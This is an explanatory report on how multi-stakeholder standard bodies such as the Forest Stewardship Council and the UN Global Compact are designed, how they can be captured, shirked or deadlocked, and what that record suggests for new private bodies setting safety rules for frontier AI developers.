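# Multi-stakeholder bodies and safety standards for frontier AI developers: the record on capture, compliance and deliberation

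## How multi-stakeholder standard bodies work and how they can fail

A multi-stakeholder initiative is a body in which companies and at least one other group (campaigners, trade unions, governments or affected communities) jointly set or oversee voluntary rules for companies. Since the 1990s such bodies have written rules for forestry, palm oil, clothing factories and mining, and their labels appear on coffee, chocolate and tinned tuna. After a series of AI safety incidents in 2026, companies and governments began to create private bodies to write and check safety rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include independent verification organisations, which California designates under a 2026 law to assess AI systems. Critics have accused many of the older bodies of serving the firms they regulate, tolerating breaches or failing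 to reach decisions. Whether the new bodies will have the same problems depends partly on how much of the older design they share.

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, traces the older bodies to a gap in the law. In the 1990s and 2000s, exposés showed multinational companies profiting from sweatshops and the clearing of forests on Indigenous land. The countries where the harm happened could not or would not hold the companies to account, and the companies' home countries had few laws covering what they did abroad. Campaigners then joined with companies and some governments to write voluntary rules.

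### The parts of a standard body

*The New Regulators?* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, counted a multi-stakeholder body as a standard-setter only if it met five criteria. Its constitution had to give more than one group a place in its main decision-making organ, it had to set standards for its members, and joining had to be voluntary. The standards had to apply in more than one country and concern company or government conduct on a matter of public concern. Forty-five bodies qualified. Voluntary membership matters most for what follows because the rules may bind a company once it joins, but the company can still leave, and everyone involved knows this when they argue about how strict a rule should be.

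Membership rules determine who may join and how much each member's vote counts. The standard is a written requirement specific enough for an outsider to judge whether a firm meets it. Assurance means checking firms against the standard through self-reports, audits or inspections, and accreditation means checking and licensing the auditors. A complaints procedure lets outsiders report a breach. Sanctions range from a demand for correction to expulsion. The regulated firms often pay for both the secretariat and the auditors.

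Bodies differ widely in which of these parts they have. The Forest Stewardship Council has elaborate versions of all of them, while the UN Global Compact lacks several.

### The Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets standards for managing forests and for tracing wood from the forest to the shop. It has over 1,000 members (FSC, *Governance*), and its highest authority is a general assembly that meets at least every three years. Under the current statutes (FSC 2026), the assembly has three chambers, each with a third of the votes. The economic chamber includes forest companies, manufacturers, retailers, trade associations, consultants and the firms that carry out FSC audits. The social chamber includes unions, Indigenous organisations and development groups, and the environmental chamber includes conservation groups. Within each chamber, members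 from the global North and the global South each hold half of the votes. Individuals may also join, but together they hold at most a tenth of the votes in each of these halves.

New members dilute only the votes of their own half-chamber, so companies gain no voting power by recruiting more companies. They could gain it by placing friendly people in another chamber. To guard against this, the statutes assign employees and consultants of companies to the economic chamber when their main interest is commercial, and assign academics according to their primary interest. The board must also keep a protocol for deciding doubtful cases.

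The FSC assembly aims for consensus, which its 2025 rules of procedure define as the absence of sustained opposition, without requiring unanimity (FSC, 2025). In practice, members decide by vote. A motion passes if members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part, and if a simple majority in each chamber and two thirds of all votes are in favour. Abstentions count towards turnout but not towards the majorities.

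This rule makes it very hard to take over the assembly by votes and rather easy to block its decisions. Companies cannot pass anything without majorities in both the social and environmental chambers. A motion backed by every social and environmental member and 49 per cent of the economic chamber would fail, despite having 83 per cent of the total vote. Because North and South each hold half of a chamber's votes, the northern companies can defeat any motion by voting together, with a sixth of the total vote. The southern social members and the northern environmental groups have the same power.

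The board follows the same pattern, with four directors from each chamber, two from the North and two from the South. Under an older English text of FSC's *Statutes*, as amended to 2014, a board decision without consensus needed seven of twelve votes, including two from each chamber. Auditing firms, trade associations and state-controlled bodies could not hold a seat under that text.

Independent certification bodies, rather than FSC itself, inspect forests. According to FSC US's *How To Become FSC® Certified*, a firm gets cost estimates from one or several of these bodies, chooses one and signs an agreement with it. One certifier, DNV GL, bases its quote on the number of audit days and adds an annual fee that goes to FSC, according to its *FSC CoC Evaluation process description* (2019). FSC's *Certification Resources* explains that FSC charges this fee to the certifiers and gets most of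 its income from it. For traders and processors, FSC calculates the fee from the forest-products turnover of each certifier's clients. The 2014 statutes require FSC to stay independent of control by commercial interests and to refuse contributions with conditions that would affect its independence. Yet both FSC and the certifiers earn more when more and larger firms hold certificates. Experiments are needed to test whether this incentive changes what auditors record.

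In 3BL Media's *Forest Management Certifications*, an auditing firm defends taking fees from the companies it audits by comparing itself with accountants, who are paid the same way. It adds that accreditors review its documents, interview its staff and shadow its audits. FSC's accreditor is Assurance Services International (ASI), which began work in 2005, according to FSC (2026). ASI can suspend a certifier, but suspension does not always stop its work. FSC UK's *ASI suspends BM TRADA* describes a certifier that missed breaches at a client and then failed to correct the problem to ASI's satisfaction. It could not sign new clients for up to six months, but it continued to audit existing ones.

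The same division of labour affects how complaints are handled. When Earthsight, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, asked FSC about recurrent problems at a company trading in Brazil, FSC replied that certification decisions rest with the certifier. FSC and ASI may test purchase and sales data across linked companies when a risk looks systemic, but otherwise the decision lies with an auditor the company has hired.

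The FSC assembly can also expel members, who need not hold a certificate. The grounds are breaching FSC's policy on the activities it will associate with, acting in bad faith, or leaving dues unpaid for two years. Any director can start the process, and so can any member backed by two others. If the accused member contests the board's finding, the case goes to the full assembly.

### The UN Global Compact

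The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. Companies that join publicly commit to principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The principles come from existing UN declarations and conventions, so the Compact has no chambers where members bargain over the wording. A company joins by sending a letter of commitment from its chief executive, then publishes a progress report each year. Nobody audits the report or inspects the company, but the Compact removes companies that stop reporting.

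MSI Integrity includes the Compact among its 40 international standard-setting initiatives, but the Compact's principles hardly fit the definition of a standard given above. Outsiders can test little about a company's support for a precautionary approach to environmental problems, for example. They can easily see whether it has filed its annual report, and the sanction is for failing to file. A company can therefore be in good standing while its conduct falls well short of the principles. FSC itself participates as a civil-society organisation, and its entry in the UN Global Compact's *Company Information* shows a letter of commitment, an "Active" status and a due date for the next report.

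The two designs carry opposite risks. FSC has specific requirements and outside audits, but a sixth of the votes can block its rule-making. The Compact has almost nothing to deadlock over and almost no way to discover a breach. Testing whether either one changes what companies do requires comparing participating companies with firms that stayed outside.

### Capture, weak compliance and deadlock

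A standards body is captured when its rules or decisions shift from its stated purpose towards the interests of the firms it regulates. One sign is that firms, or people they pay, hold most of the seats, draft the text or supply most of the money. Another is that a requirement firms opposed grew weaker between the draft and the final version, with no new evidence to explain the change. A third is that a standard requires little beyond what members already did when they joined. None of these signs proves capture, because companies sometimes win an argument by being right about what is feasible. Establishing capture requires evidence that the result harmed the body's purpose, as well as evidence that firms liked it.

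Compliance is the degree to which firms do what the standard requires, as distinct from joining or reporting. It is weak when outsiders keep finding breaches at sites that auditors have passed, when firms rarely lose a certificate over serious findings, or when members behave no better than similar non-members. Forestry around Gisborne, New Zealand, is an example of the first sign. After residents and green groups complained, the accreditor, ASI, sent an assessor, who found serious shortcomings in the procedures of two FSC certifiers, according to the NZ Herald. Each certifier received four major non-conformities, and ASI could consider suspension at five. ASI did its job here, but only after local people had noticed what the paid audits had missed. One region is too little evidence to judge how common this is.

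Deadlock occurs when a body fails to adopt or update a standard because some group can block it. The clearest sign is a proposal that has wide support but fails because one group votes against it. Other signs are the same proposal coming back at meeting after meeting, and a standard that stays the same while the industry changes.

A count of failed motions shows little by itself, since a healthy assembly rejects bad ideas, so it is more informative to follow the same ideas over time. At FSC's 2025 assembly in Panama, members tabled 42 motions and, according to FSC, voted on 36; FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists 16 as passed. That list does not include the proposals for a fourth, Indigenous chamber and for stronger oversight of auditors, and a motion on the handling of complaints never came to a vote. Earlier failed motions in FSC's *Motions Outcome* include system-wide tracking of wood volumes,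 a way to catch traders who sell more certified wood than they bought, and more frequent audits of Indigenous peoples' rights. In 2025 members passed a motion for a "roadmap" on volume control. They also settled how to treat large untouched forests, a question that, according to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, they had debated for more than a decade. This evidence suggests that FSC is slow but not deadlocked.

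Deadlock and capture can be hard to tell apart, because firms that the existing rule suits need only block a new one. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* claims that the wood industry organised to veto the most important changes at the 2022 assembly in Bali. Earthsight is a critic of the industry, and its claim is harder for outsiders to check because FSC reserves the full details of motions for its members. Evidence of who blocks which motions would distinguish the two failures. If campaigners block about as often as companies, the problem is the voting rule. If the vetoes come mostly from companies and fall on costly requirements, the deadlock is a form of capture.

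### Neighbouring types of body

Several types of body are called standard-setters, and evidence about one type does not automatically apply to another. A self-regulatory organisation is run or funded by an industry and makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government supervisor. American stockbrokers, for instance, answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Campaigners have no guaranteed vote in such a body, so it is more exposed to capture from the outset than FSC is, but where the law requires membership, a firm cannot simply leave because it dislikes a penalty. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies that publishes safety guidance, also has industry members but cannot punish them.

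The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (quoted in Roberts and Ziosi, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). Its members are national standards institutes, and experts, many of them from companies, draft the texts. ISO does not certify anyone, and its standards gain force when a government or a large buyer demands them. In Europe, two regional counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Following these standards is voluntary, but a company that does so will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. This gives the standards close to the force of law, although their drafters answer to no electorate.

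A public regulator has legal power over firms that never agreed to its rules, and courts and legislatures can hold it to account. MSI Integrity complains that multi-stakeholder bodies regulate in the public domain without that accountability. California's independent verification organisations will fall between these types, as private assessors licensed by the state.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

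Theory is needed to predict which firms have reason to join, shirk or block, so that other evidence can test those predictions. Surveys show how common a design feature is, but *The New Regulators?* took its data from the bodies' own websites and did not check whether a complaints procedure on paper had ever helped anyone. Comparing members with non-members is better, provided the two groups were alike to begin with. Companies that already behave well can join with little effort, and a plain comparison wrongly credits the body for their existing good behavior. Matched comparisons try to remove this error by pairing each member with a similar non-member.

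Experiments go further, because a researcher who assigns auditors at random, or changes who pays them, can separate the effect of the fee from everything else about a firm. But researchers can hardly run experiments on boards, where capture and deadlock happen. Case histories cover boards in detail, with minutes, drafts and votes, but they are biased towards scandals because few people write the history of a committee that worked. Studies of forestry and clothing factories also don't show how AI developers behave when a rule would delay a product, so the conduct of AI companies and AI standards committees needs separate study, though it is difficult to observe. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, partly because many standards organisations publish very little about who proposes a standard or takes part in drafting it, and no public dataset records which companies adopt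 one.

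## Theory: why firms join, shirk, dominate or block

Joining a voluntary body commits a firm to costs that the law does not impose. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, by the political scientists Prakash and Potoski, offers the most developed explanation of why firms join anyway. They treat a voluntary programme as a club, which in economics means an arrangement that gives its members a shared benefit and excludes outsiders from it. In a voluntary programme, that benefit is the programme's reputation.

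### Clubs and the price of a good name

A factory can cut its emissions on its own, but customers, neighbours and regulators see little of what happens inside it and may not believe its account. Joining a voluntary programme makes its claim more believable, partly because a firm can rewrite its own policy more easily than a programme's rules. The main cost of membership is meeting those rules, and any fee is minor. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash cite estimates that a facility spent from $25,000 to over $100,000 to set up and audit a system that satisfied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard launched in 1996.

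Some firms gain more than others from joining a voluntary standard. Firms with excellent records may already have the reputation that joining would bring, while firms with the worst records may face costs larger than any goodwill they could earn. Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 appealed most to firms between these extremes.

Strict rules make a label worth more, but they also put firms off. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, point out that a programme's total effect is the number of members multiplied by the improvement per member. In an invented example, a strict programme that cuts pollution by 40 units at each of 10 firms achieves 400, while a lax one that cuts 5 units at each of 100 firms achieves 500. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe the same tension in US Environmental Protection Agency programmes, and found that those offering the most relief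 from regulation tended to have the fewest members.

### Why members shirk

Once a firm has joined, it can profit by leaving the effort to others, which economists call free-riding. Members share the label's goodwill, so a firm that ignores the rules saves the whole cost of compliance but bears only a fraction of the damage to the label. Suppose that compliance costs each member 50 and that one member's shirking costs the label 300 in goodwill, spread equally among the members. The shirker saves 50 and loses 3 in a club of 100, but it would lose 60 in a club of five, where it does better to comply even if nobody inspects it.

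Larger clubs need enforcement. A firm that weighs only money will comply if

p × L ≥ c

where c is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, and L is the loss that follows detection. If compliance costs 50, detection costs the firm 200 and audits find one breach in ten, the expected loss from shirking is 20, and the firm shirks. The club could raise the chance of detection to 25 per cent, at which point the expected loss equals the cost and the firm complies. It could also leave detection at 10 per cent and raise the loss to 500.

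Potoski and Prakash (2013) name three "swords" against shirking: outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. Audits raise p, the chance that a shirking firm is caught, and sanctions raise L, what it loses if caught. Disclosure can raise both, because outsiders who read the results may spot what the auditor missed and may punish the firm themselves. Since p and L multiply, a club with perfect audits but no penalties deters nobody. The UN Global Compact has nearly the opposite problem, because it can expel members but has no inspectors to find breaches of its principles.

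A voluntary body has trouble raising L, the loss from a detected breach, very far, because a member can resign if the penalty exceeds what membership is worth. This limit also affects which firms apply. Suppose that membership is worth 200 to any firm and that a firm loses all 200 if the club detects a breach. An honest member with a compliance cost of 50 gains 150. A much less safe firm, for which compliance would cost 300, would lose 100 by joining honestly. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, that firm can join, ignore the rules and expect to gain 180.

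Raising detection to 25 per cent makes the cleaner firm comply, but the dirty one still joins without complying, because it can expect to keep 150. Expulsion alone will never keep such a firm out, since losing only its membership leaves it no worse off than if it had never joined. The club has to inspect firms before admitting them, or publicise expulsions so widely that being expelled is worse than never joining. Otherwise the worst firms accumulate in the club, the label loses value, and honest members have less reason to stay.

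ISO 14001 has some of these weaknesses. Potoski and Prakash noted that it admitted firms with poor compliance records and seemed to have no mechanism for punishing members that ignored the standard, although it required annual recertification audits. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, threatened to expel companies that consistently fell short. Potoski and Prakash nevertheless expected ISO 14001 to improve compliance with the law, because some firms break rules without knowing what they require, and a management system directs managers' attention to the problem.

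The inequality therefore covers only deliberate shirking. A small supplier that joined because a large customer insisted may lack the staff to comply, and heavier penalties would not give it that staff. Sociologists add that members of an industry can teach one another what conduct is acceptable, and the founders of the Global Compact designed it as a learning network of this kind. Enforcement, training and peer pressure address different causes of non-compliance, so a body that misjudges why its members fall short will choose the wrong remedy.

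The loss L also depends on people outside the club. Consumers can free-ride too, by leaving others to pay extra for the responsible product. Potoski and Prakash suggest that this is less of a problem where buyers benefit personally, as with organic food, which many people buy for their health. Some audiences punish firms for staying out but don't reward them for joining, and investors may treat a chemical company's membership this way. A firm facing such an audience will want the certificate but has little reason to do more than is needed to get and keep it.

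### Capture through seats, money and information

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. His reasoning depends on how much each party has at stake. If a rule cost ten firms 5 million each and gave a million people 100 each, its benefits would total 100 million against costs of 50 million. Yet each firm would pay up to 5 million to stop the rule, while no beneficiary would pay more than 100 to save it. Ten firms can also organise more easily than a million people.

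Stigler was writing about state agencies. A multi-stakeholder body answers part of his argument by giving dispersed interests organised representatives and guaranteed seats, as FSC does with its social and environmental chambers. But members also influence a standard before the final vote, in committees that draft the text over months of meetings. A large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting, while a campaign group with ten staff cannot.

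Money can influence a standards body without anyone offering a bribe. A body that depends on certification fees, as FSC does, risks losing income whenever it withdraws a certificate or adopts a demanding rule. Its staff may sincerely come to see a larger membership as the mission.

Voting rules do least to correct firms' information advantage. Firms know what a measure would cost and whether it would work, and other members have to trust them or pay to find out. Mueller and Yoo (2025) favour private standards for AI, but concede in *Taking Standards Seriously* that the people with the deepest technical expertise often have interests that diverge from the public's, while those who best represent the public tend to lack that expertise. A campaigner with a veto may still vote for a weak rule if every engineer in the room says a stronger one is impossible.

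Influence of this kind is hard to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected that scholars often diagnosed capture merely because an industry had benefited. Their test requires the analyst to give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

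Carpenter and Moss also reserve the term "capture" for consistent or repeated influence, so a single vote that goes industry's way does not qualify. They separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. The distinction affects the remedy, since a weakly captured body is worth repairing.

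A standards body's stated purpose can serve as the account of the public interest, and its drafts and minutes can show who pressed for a weaker text. The test works better for a diluted rule than for a blocked one. When firms block a rule, the text does not change, so the analyst has to argue about what the body would have adopted without them. Earthsight's complaint about vetoes at FSC's 2022 assembly has this problem.

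### Competition between standard-setters

Firms can often choose which body to satisfy. In forestry, industry groups responded to FSC by creating their own labels. Mueller and Yoo see benefits in rivalry, because participants who dislike one body can move to another. Their example is the World Wide Web Consortium, which Tim Berners-Lee and several other browser developers founded in the 1990s, frustrated by how slowly the Internet Engineering Task Force worked. There, rivalry sped up rules that most participants wanted. But a safety rule may cost a firm more than it returns, and the firm may then look for a less strict body rather than a faster one.

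In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse how a sponsor, such as a firm that wants others to adopt its technology, chooses a certifier. The certifier examines the offering, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users.

Suppose that buyers adopt a product only if they think it is at least 80 per cent likely to be sound, and that before a certifier examines it, nobody knows whether it is. Lenient and strict certifiers both approve all sound products, but a lenient certifier also approves half of the unsound ones, and a strict certifier a tenth.

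| Buyers' estimate before certification | Certifier | Chance of approval | Buyers' estimate after approval | Do buyers adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Lenient | 85% | 82% | Yes |
| 70% | Strict | 73% | 96% | Yes |
| 40% | Lenient | 70% | 57% | No |
| 40% | Strict | 46% | 87% | Yes |

The well-regarded maker chooses the lenient certifier because its approval is easier to get and still convinces buyers, while the maker with the weaker reputation has to risk the strict one. Lerner and Tirole show more generally that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, tested the model on real standards bodies and found that sponsor-friendly bodies asked for fewer concessions and tended to receive higher-quality standards. A firm's choice of a friendly certifier is therefore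 weak evidence that it has something to hide.

Lerner and Tirole also find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation reduces welfare when it is attractive. These results depend on users knowing how strict each certifier is. If buyers in the example could not tell the certifiers or the makers apart, every maker would go to the lenient certifier. With equal numbers of each kind of maker, only 71 per cent of approved products would be sound, and buyers would stop trusting the label. The results also depend on users bearing the consequences of a bad choice. When the harm falls on people who live near a forest or downstream of a factory, buyers may be content with the lenient certifier even if they know how lenient it is.

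Accurate labels can also do harm in combination. Fischer and Lyon, in *Competing Environmental Labels*, find that the environmental benefits may be smaller when an industry label competes with an NGO's label than when the NGO's label stands alone. This can happen, for example, when a firm that would have met the NGO's rule settles for the industry's easier one. NGOs also compete with each other, and *Inefficient NGO labels* shows that an established NGO may narrow the scope of its label to keep rivals out.

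Firms can shop around for a certifier more easily when rejections are secret. According to *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013), certifiers may hide the names of failed applicants partly because sellers fear the stigma, and rejected sellers then apply to lower-ranked certifiers. A body that published its refusals would make it harder for rejected firms to apply elsewhere, but fewer firms would apply to it in the first place.

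Mueller and Yoo think a race to the bottom is unlikely. If companies left for a more lenient body while campaigners and academics stayed behind and wrote a stricter standard, the companies would risk a public backlash and perhaps a law. This deterrent works only if the public notices the difference. A study of 352 eco-labels, described in LSE Business Review (2018), found that a label's sponsor can be a useful cue to the strength of its rules, and consumers can identify the sponsor more easily than they can read the rules. Competition is thus most likely to raise standards when the audience can rank the labels and cares about what they protect. Otherwise, firms have good reason to choose the cheapest label that looks respectable.

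### Argument, bargaining and vetoes

The management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo are more hopeful about what happens inside these bodies. *Toward a Political Conception of Corporate Responsibility* (2007) draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is legitimate if the people it affects could accept it after open argument. Scherer and Palazzo argue that companies operating where states are too weak to regulate them should debate the rules publicly with civil society, and they discuss FSC as an example.

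Debate could improve both the rules and compliance with them. A company that calls a measure impossible has to explain why to people who may know enough to dispute the claim. Members may find a version of the measure that none of them had thought of. Firms that lose a debate may also accept the outcome more readily, and shirk less, if they had a fair hearing.

Sceptics reply that companies bring more staff and more data, and can more easily walk away. If the talks fail, existing practice continues, which usually suits the companies and leaves the campaigners with nothing. A party that loses little from failure can hold out for the terms it wants, however good the opposing arguments are. If Scherer and Palazzo are right, companies should sometimes give ground after hearing a good argument, with nothing else having changed, whereas the sceptics' account implies that concessions should come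 when a boycott or a law is in prospect.

Vetoes add a separate problem, because they hold a standard in place when the industry changes and the standard should change too. Bodies still have sound reasons to adopt them. Potoski and Prakash (2013) observe that a programme's sponsors can break their commitments in two ways. They can quietly dilute the rules once the label has a good reputation, or tighten them once firms have made investments that they would lose by leaving. Supermajority rules protect against both by letting a minority block changes. ISO, they report, requires approval from two thirds of the members that took part in drafting and three quarters of all voting members.

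If three chambers must all agree, and each does so independently with probability 0.7, a proposal passes with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, even though each chamber favours most proposals. If each of FSC's six half-chambers voted as a block, the same arithmetic would give about 12 per cent.

Independence here means that one chamber's vote gives no clue to how the others will vote, which is rarely true. If all three chambers like the same 70 per cent of proposals, 70 per cent pass. If each rejects a different 30 per cent, only 10 per cent pass, which is closer to what one would expect when campaigners want what companies resist. A proposal with an independent 34 per cent chance at each of three assemblies has a 72 per cent chance of passing at least once, but trying again doesn't help if the same group objects every time.

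The calculation also treats proposals as fixed, but people write them with the veto in mind. Campaigners who expect a strict motion to fail may propose a mild one or none at all, so a body can pass most of its motions while its standard barely changes. It is also impossible to tell from a pass rate alone which chamber is blocking motions. FSC's 2025 assembly passed 44 per cent of the motions it voted on. That rate could result from three independent chambers each approving 76 per cent of motions, or from two chambers approving everything and a third rejecting more than half.

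### When theorists expect success

Voluntary bodies should work best where there are few firms, because each firm then bears a larger share of the damage from its own shirking and can more easily watch the others. Potoski and Prakash (2013) add that large or profitable firms often take the lead, as they did with Responsible Care, because a bad industry reputation hurts them most. But Stigler's argument implies that a handful of firms can also easily coordinate against a rule they dislike.

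Violations are easier to detect when outsiders can see a firm's conduct. Neighbours, journalists and customers can catch some of them, for example by photographing a felled forest, so the body depends less on auditors whom the firms pay. If outsiders cannot see the conduct, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on the access that firms allow.

Firms that share a reputation have a reason to care about each other's behaviour. An accident at one chemical plant can turn the public against the whole industry, so the other companies gain from preventing it. For the same reason, they gain from hiding a breach. Shared reputation therefore helps most when outsiders are likely to discover breaches anyway, because concealment then adds to the damage.

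The remaining condition is a credible threat of regulation. The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal argue that the possibility of state intervention strengthens voluntary measures. In a 2008 study of self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries, Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that the prospect of legislation pushed firms towards voluntary commitments.

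The size of the legislative threat limits how much firms will spend on a voluntary programme. Suppose that a law would cost each firm 400, and that a serious voluntary programme would cut the chance of the law from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The programme saves each firm 80 on average, so a compliance cost of 50 is worth paying. If an election cuts the original chance to 12 per cent, and the programme would still lower it to 10, the programme saves only 8, and firms will support little more than a token programme.

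Even a strong threat of regulation does not solve the free-rider problem, because every firm in the industry benefits if no law is passed, including those that shirked or never joined. A government can change this by aiming the threat at individual firms, for example with a law that exempts only those that comply with the voluntary standard. A general threat may also fade because the body appears to be working. Potoski and Prakash describe a view of voluntary programmes as a way to head off regulation by persuading people that someone is already dealing with the problem. Mueller and Yoo want governments to keep monitoring the industry and periodically reassess whether to intervene, so that firms still face the threat after the body is set up.

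## Surveys across many initiatives

Theory predicts that a voluntary body will work poorly if it cannot detect breaches, cannot punish them, or leaves its decisions to the firms it regulates. In 2017, MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center counted how many existing bodies had rules against these weaknesses. In 2020, after a decade of work on the subject, MSI Integrity concluded that the bodies had failed to protect human rights. The counts are fairly solid, but they cannot support this conclusion on their own, and several people who had built or run such bodies disputed it.

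### The 2017 database

Two researchers separately recorded the features of each of the 45 bodies, and a third reconciled their answers. The team then sent the results to the bodies, and ten replied with corrections or clarifications. Over 80 per cent of the bodies date from before 2010, and only three had started in the previous five years.

| Feature | Bodies with it |
|---|---|
| Companies and civil society both on the main decision-making board | 43 of 44 (98%) |
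| Governments on the board | 19 of 44 (43%) |
| Affected workers or communities on the board | 6 of 44 (14%) |
| Equal numbers of company and civil-society members on the board | 7 of 43 (16%) |
| One group at least twice as large as any other on the board | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| Some evaluation of members' compliance | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Compulsory third-party audits or assessments | 38 of 45 (84%) |
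| Published evaluation reports | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Power to sanction members | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Complaints procedure open to outsiders | 18 of 45 (40%) |

Some totals are 43 or 44 because two bodies did not fully disclose who sat on their boards.

Civil-society groups held the most seats on 18 boards and companies on 16, so these figures do not show companies taking over boards by outnumbering other groups. Seat counts also mean little without the voting rules, since a group with twice as many seats gains no extra voting power if each group's votes carry equal total weight, as in FSC's assembly. Three bodies had neither balanced seats nor balanced votes: the ICTI Care Process, which covers toy factories, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, and the Program for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, a rival of FSC. On their boards, companies had at least four times as many seats as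 any other group.

Of the 45 bodies, 35 could punish members, but an outsider could compare what the evaluators found with what the body did about it at only 13 of them, or 12 by another count in the same survey. Of the other 22, two required no outside evaluation: the Global Compact and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which cover how oil and mining companies use guards and soldiers. Seven evaluated members without requiring a written report, and 13 required reports but kept them private.

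### The six findings of *Not Fit-for-Purpose*

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 bodies, including FSC, the Global Compact and Fairtrade International. Its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of the bodies' procedures and policies, and sat in on meetings. They reached six findings, some much better supported than others.

One claim is that the bodies became influential but are now losing credibility. At least 16 of the 23 national plans for carrying out the UN's principles on business and human rights mention such bodies, and 13 of the world's 20 largest companies by revenue take part in one. The evidence that they are losing credibility is thinner. Some campaign groups have left individual bodies, and people have complained about several bodies to the contact points that governments run under the rules of the OECD, a group of mostly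 rich countries.

MSI Integrity found that companies hold more power than campaigners even where campaigners have seats. Affected people sat on 13 per cent of boards. Under majority and consensus rules, campaigners must win over companies to pass any reform, and the slow technical work uses up their small budgets. The most direct evidence comes from interviews with almost 120 workers and residents near participating companies in the Philippines, Nigeria and Cameroon. In MSI Integrity's *Interview and Webinar*, its director, Amelia Evans, said that these people knew very little about the bodies and rarely knew that they could complain. Interviews in three countries cannot establish how common this is across 40 bodies, but they explain how a complaints procedure can go unused.

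The survey found that many standards are weak or narrow. Among eight prominent supply-chain bodies, more than half encouraged or mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required a living wage by a fixed date. Only two recognised the need for responsible purchasing, although buyers who pay below cost or demand quick delivery push suppliers towards abuse. Labels on coffee, wood or palm oil may cover only the place of production, leaving out washing, packing and shipping. Documents are good evidence of what a standard requires, but the sample is small, and the other 32 bodies may have better or worse standards.

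MSI Integrity also found monitoring inadequate. It compared the procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest bodies, and none dealt with the full range of problems that workers face when they speak to an auditor, such as reprisals or the lack of an independent interpreter. Most bodies required no unannounced visits. As examples, MSI Integrity cites a garment factory in Pakistan that Social Accountability International certified as safe three weeks before a fire killed nearly 300 workers, and Sri Lankan tea plantations that held slavery-free certificates in 2019 while paying as little as 14 US cents a day. These cases show that audits can miss terrible conditions, but not how often they do, because nobody counted the audits that worked.

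Of the 40 bodies, 27 had a procedure for seeking redress. Only ten bodies published complaints information online in a language other than English, six offered complainants help, and seven disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints. Three required the injured people's views when deciding on a remedy. A worker who reads no English and has no adviser would struggle to use most of these procedures.

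Only five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effects on the people they aim to protect in the previous five years. Most of the 20 either claimed broad benefits without evidence or published nothing about their impact. Several instead cited the number of factories audited or countries covered. According to MSI Integrity, reviews by outside researchers found benefits that were sparse, limited and often specific to one setting, with mixed results in farming and forestry, where most of the research has taken place.

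MSI Integrity concluded that the bodies "are not effective tools for holding corporations accountable". It still thought them useful for learning, experimentation and building trust between companies and their critics. It also accepted that they could do good where a company genuinely wanted to change, but little once it no longer did. It therefore argued that governments should treat the existence of such a body as a sign that a law is missing, and pass one.

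### From missing rules to failure

The surveys are more reliable evidence that a safeguard is missing than that one works, because a body can have a complaints procedure on paper and still ignore every complaint. The table's figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the share of bodies with working protections.

Showing that the bodies do no good is harder. MSI Integrity writes in its *Background* that documenting the effects of 40 bodies was well beyond its capacities. Sparse evidence of benefit could mean that there was no benefit, a small one, or one that nobody measured. MSI Integrity argues in response that a body offering assurances to the public ought to publish enough for outsiders to check them. That is a good reason for a government not to accept a certificate in place of an inspection, but a much weaker reason to think that workers would be no worse off if the body closed.

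The two surveys cannot show a trend. The share of bodies with a complaints procedure rose from 40 per cent in 2017 to 68 per cent in 2020. Dropping five bodies without a procedure from the first sample would have raised the share only to 45 per cent, so either many bodies added a procedure in three years or the researchers counted differently. The number with power to discipline members fell from 35 to 18, but it is very unlikely that 17 bodies gave up that power.

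Before 2020, MSI Integrity evaluated individual bodies and recommended improvements, and in 2017 it was still asking researchers to find out when such bodies could hold companies to account. By 2020 it had decided that the corporation itself was the problem, and it turned to promoting businesses owned by workers and communities. The survey counts do not account for this shift, since the share of boards that included affected people barely moved and the share with complaints procedures rose. Ten years of interviews and stalled reforms may well explain it. But Evans also argued that these bodies "share power with corporations, rather than restrict or limit that power". On that view, no redesign that kept companies on the board would be enough, a claim that a survey of existing designs cannot settle.

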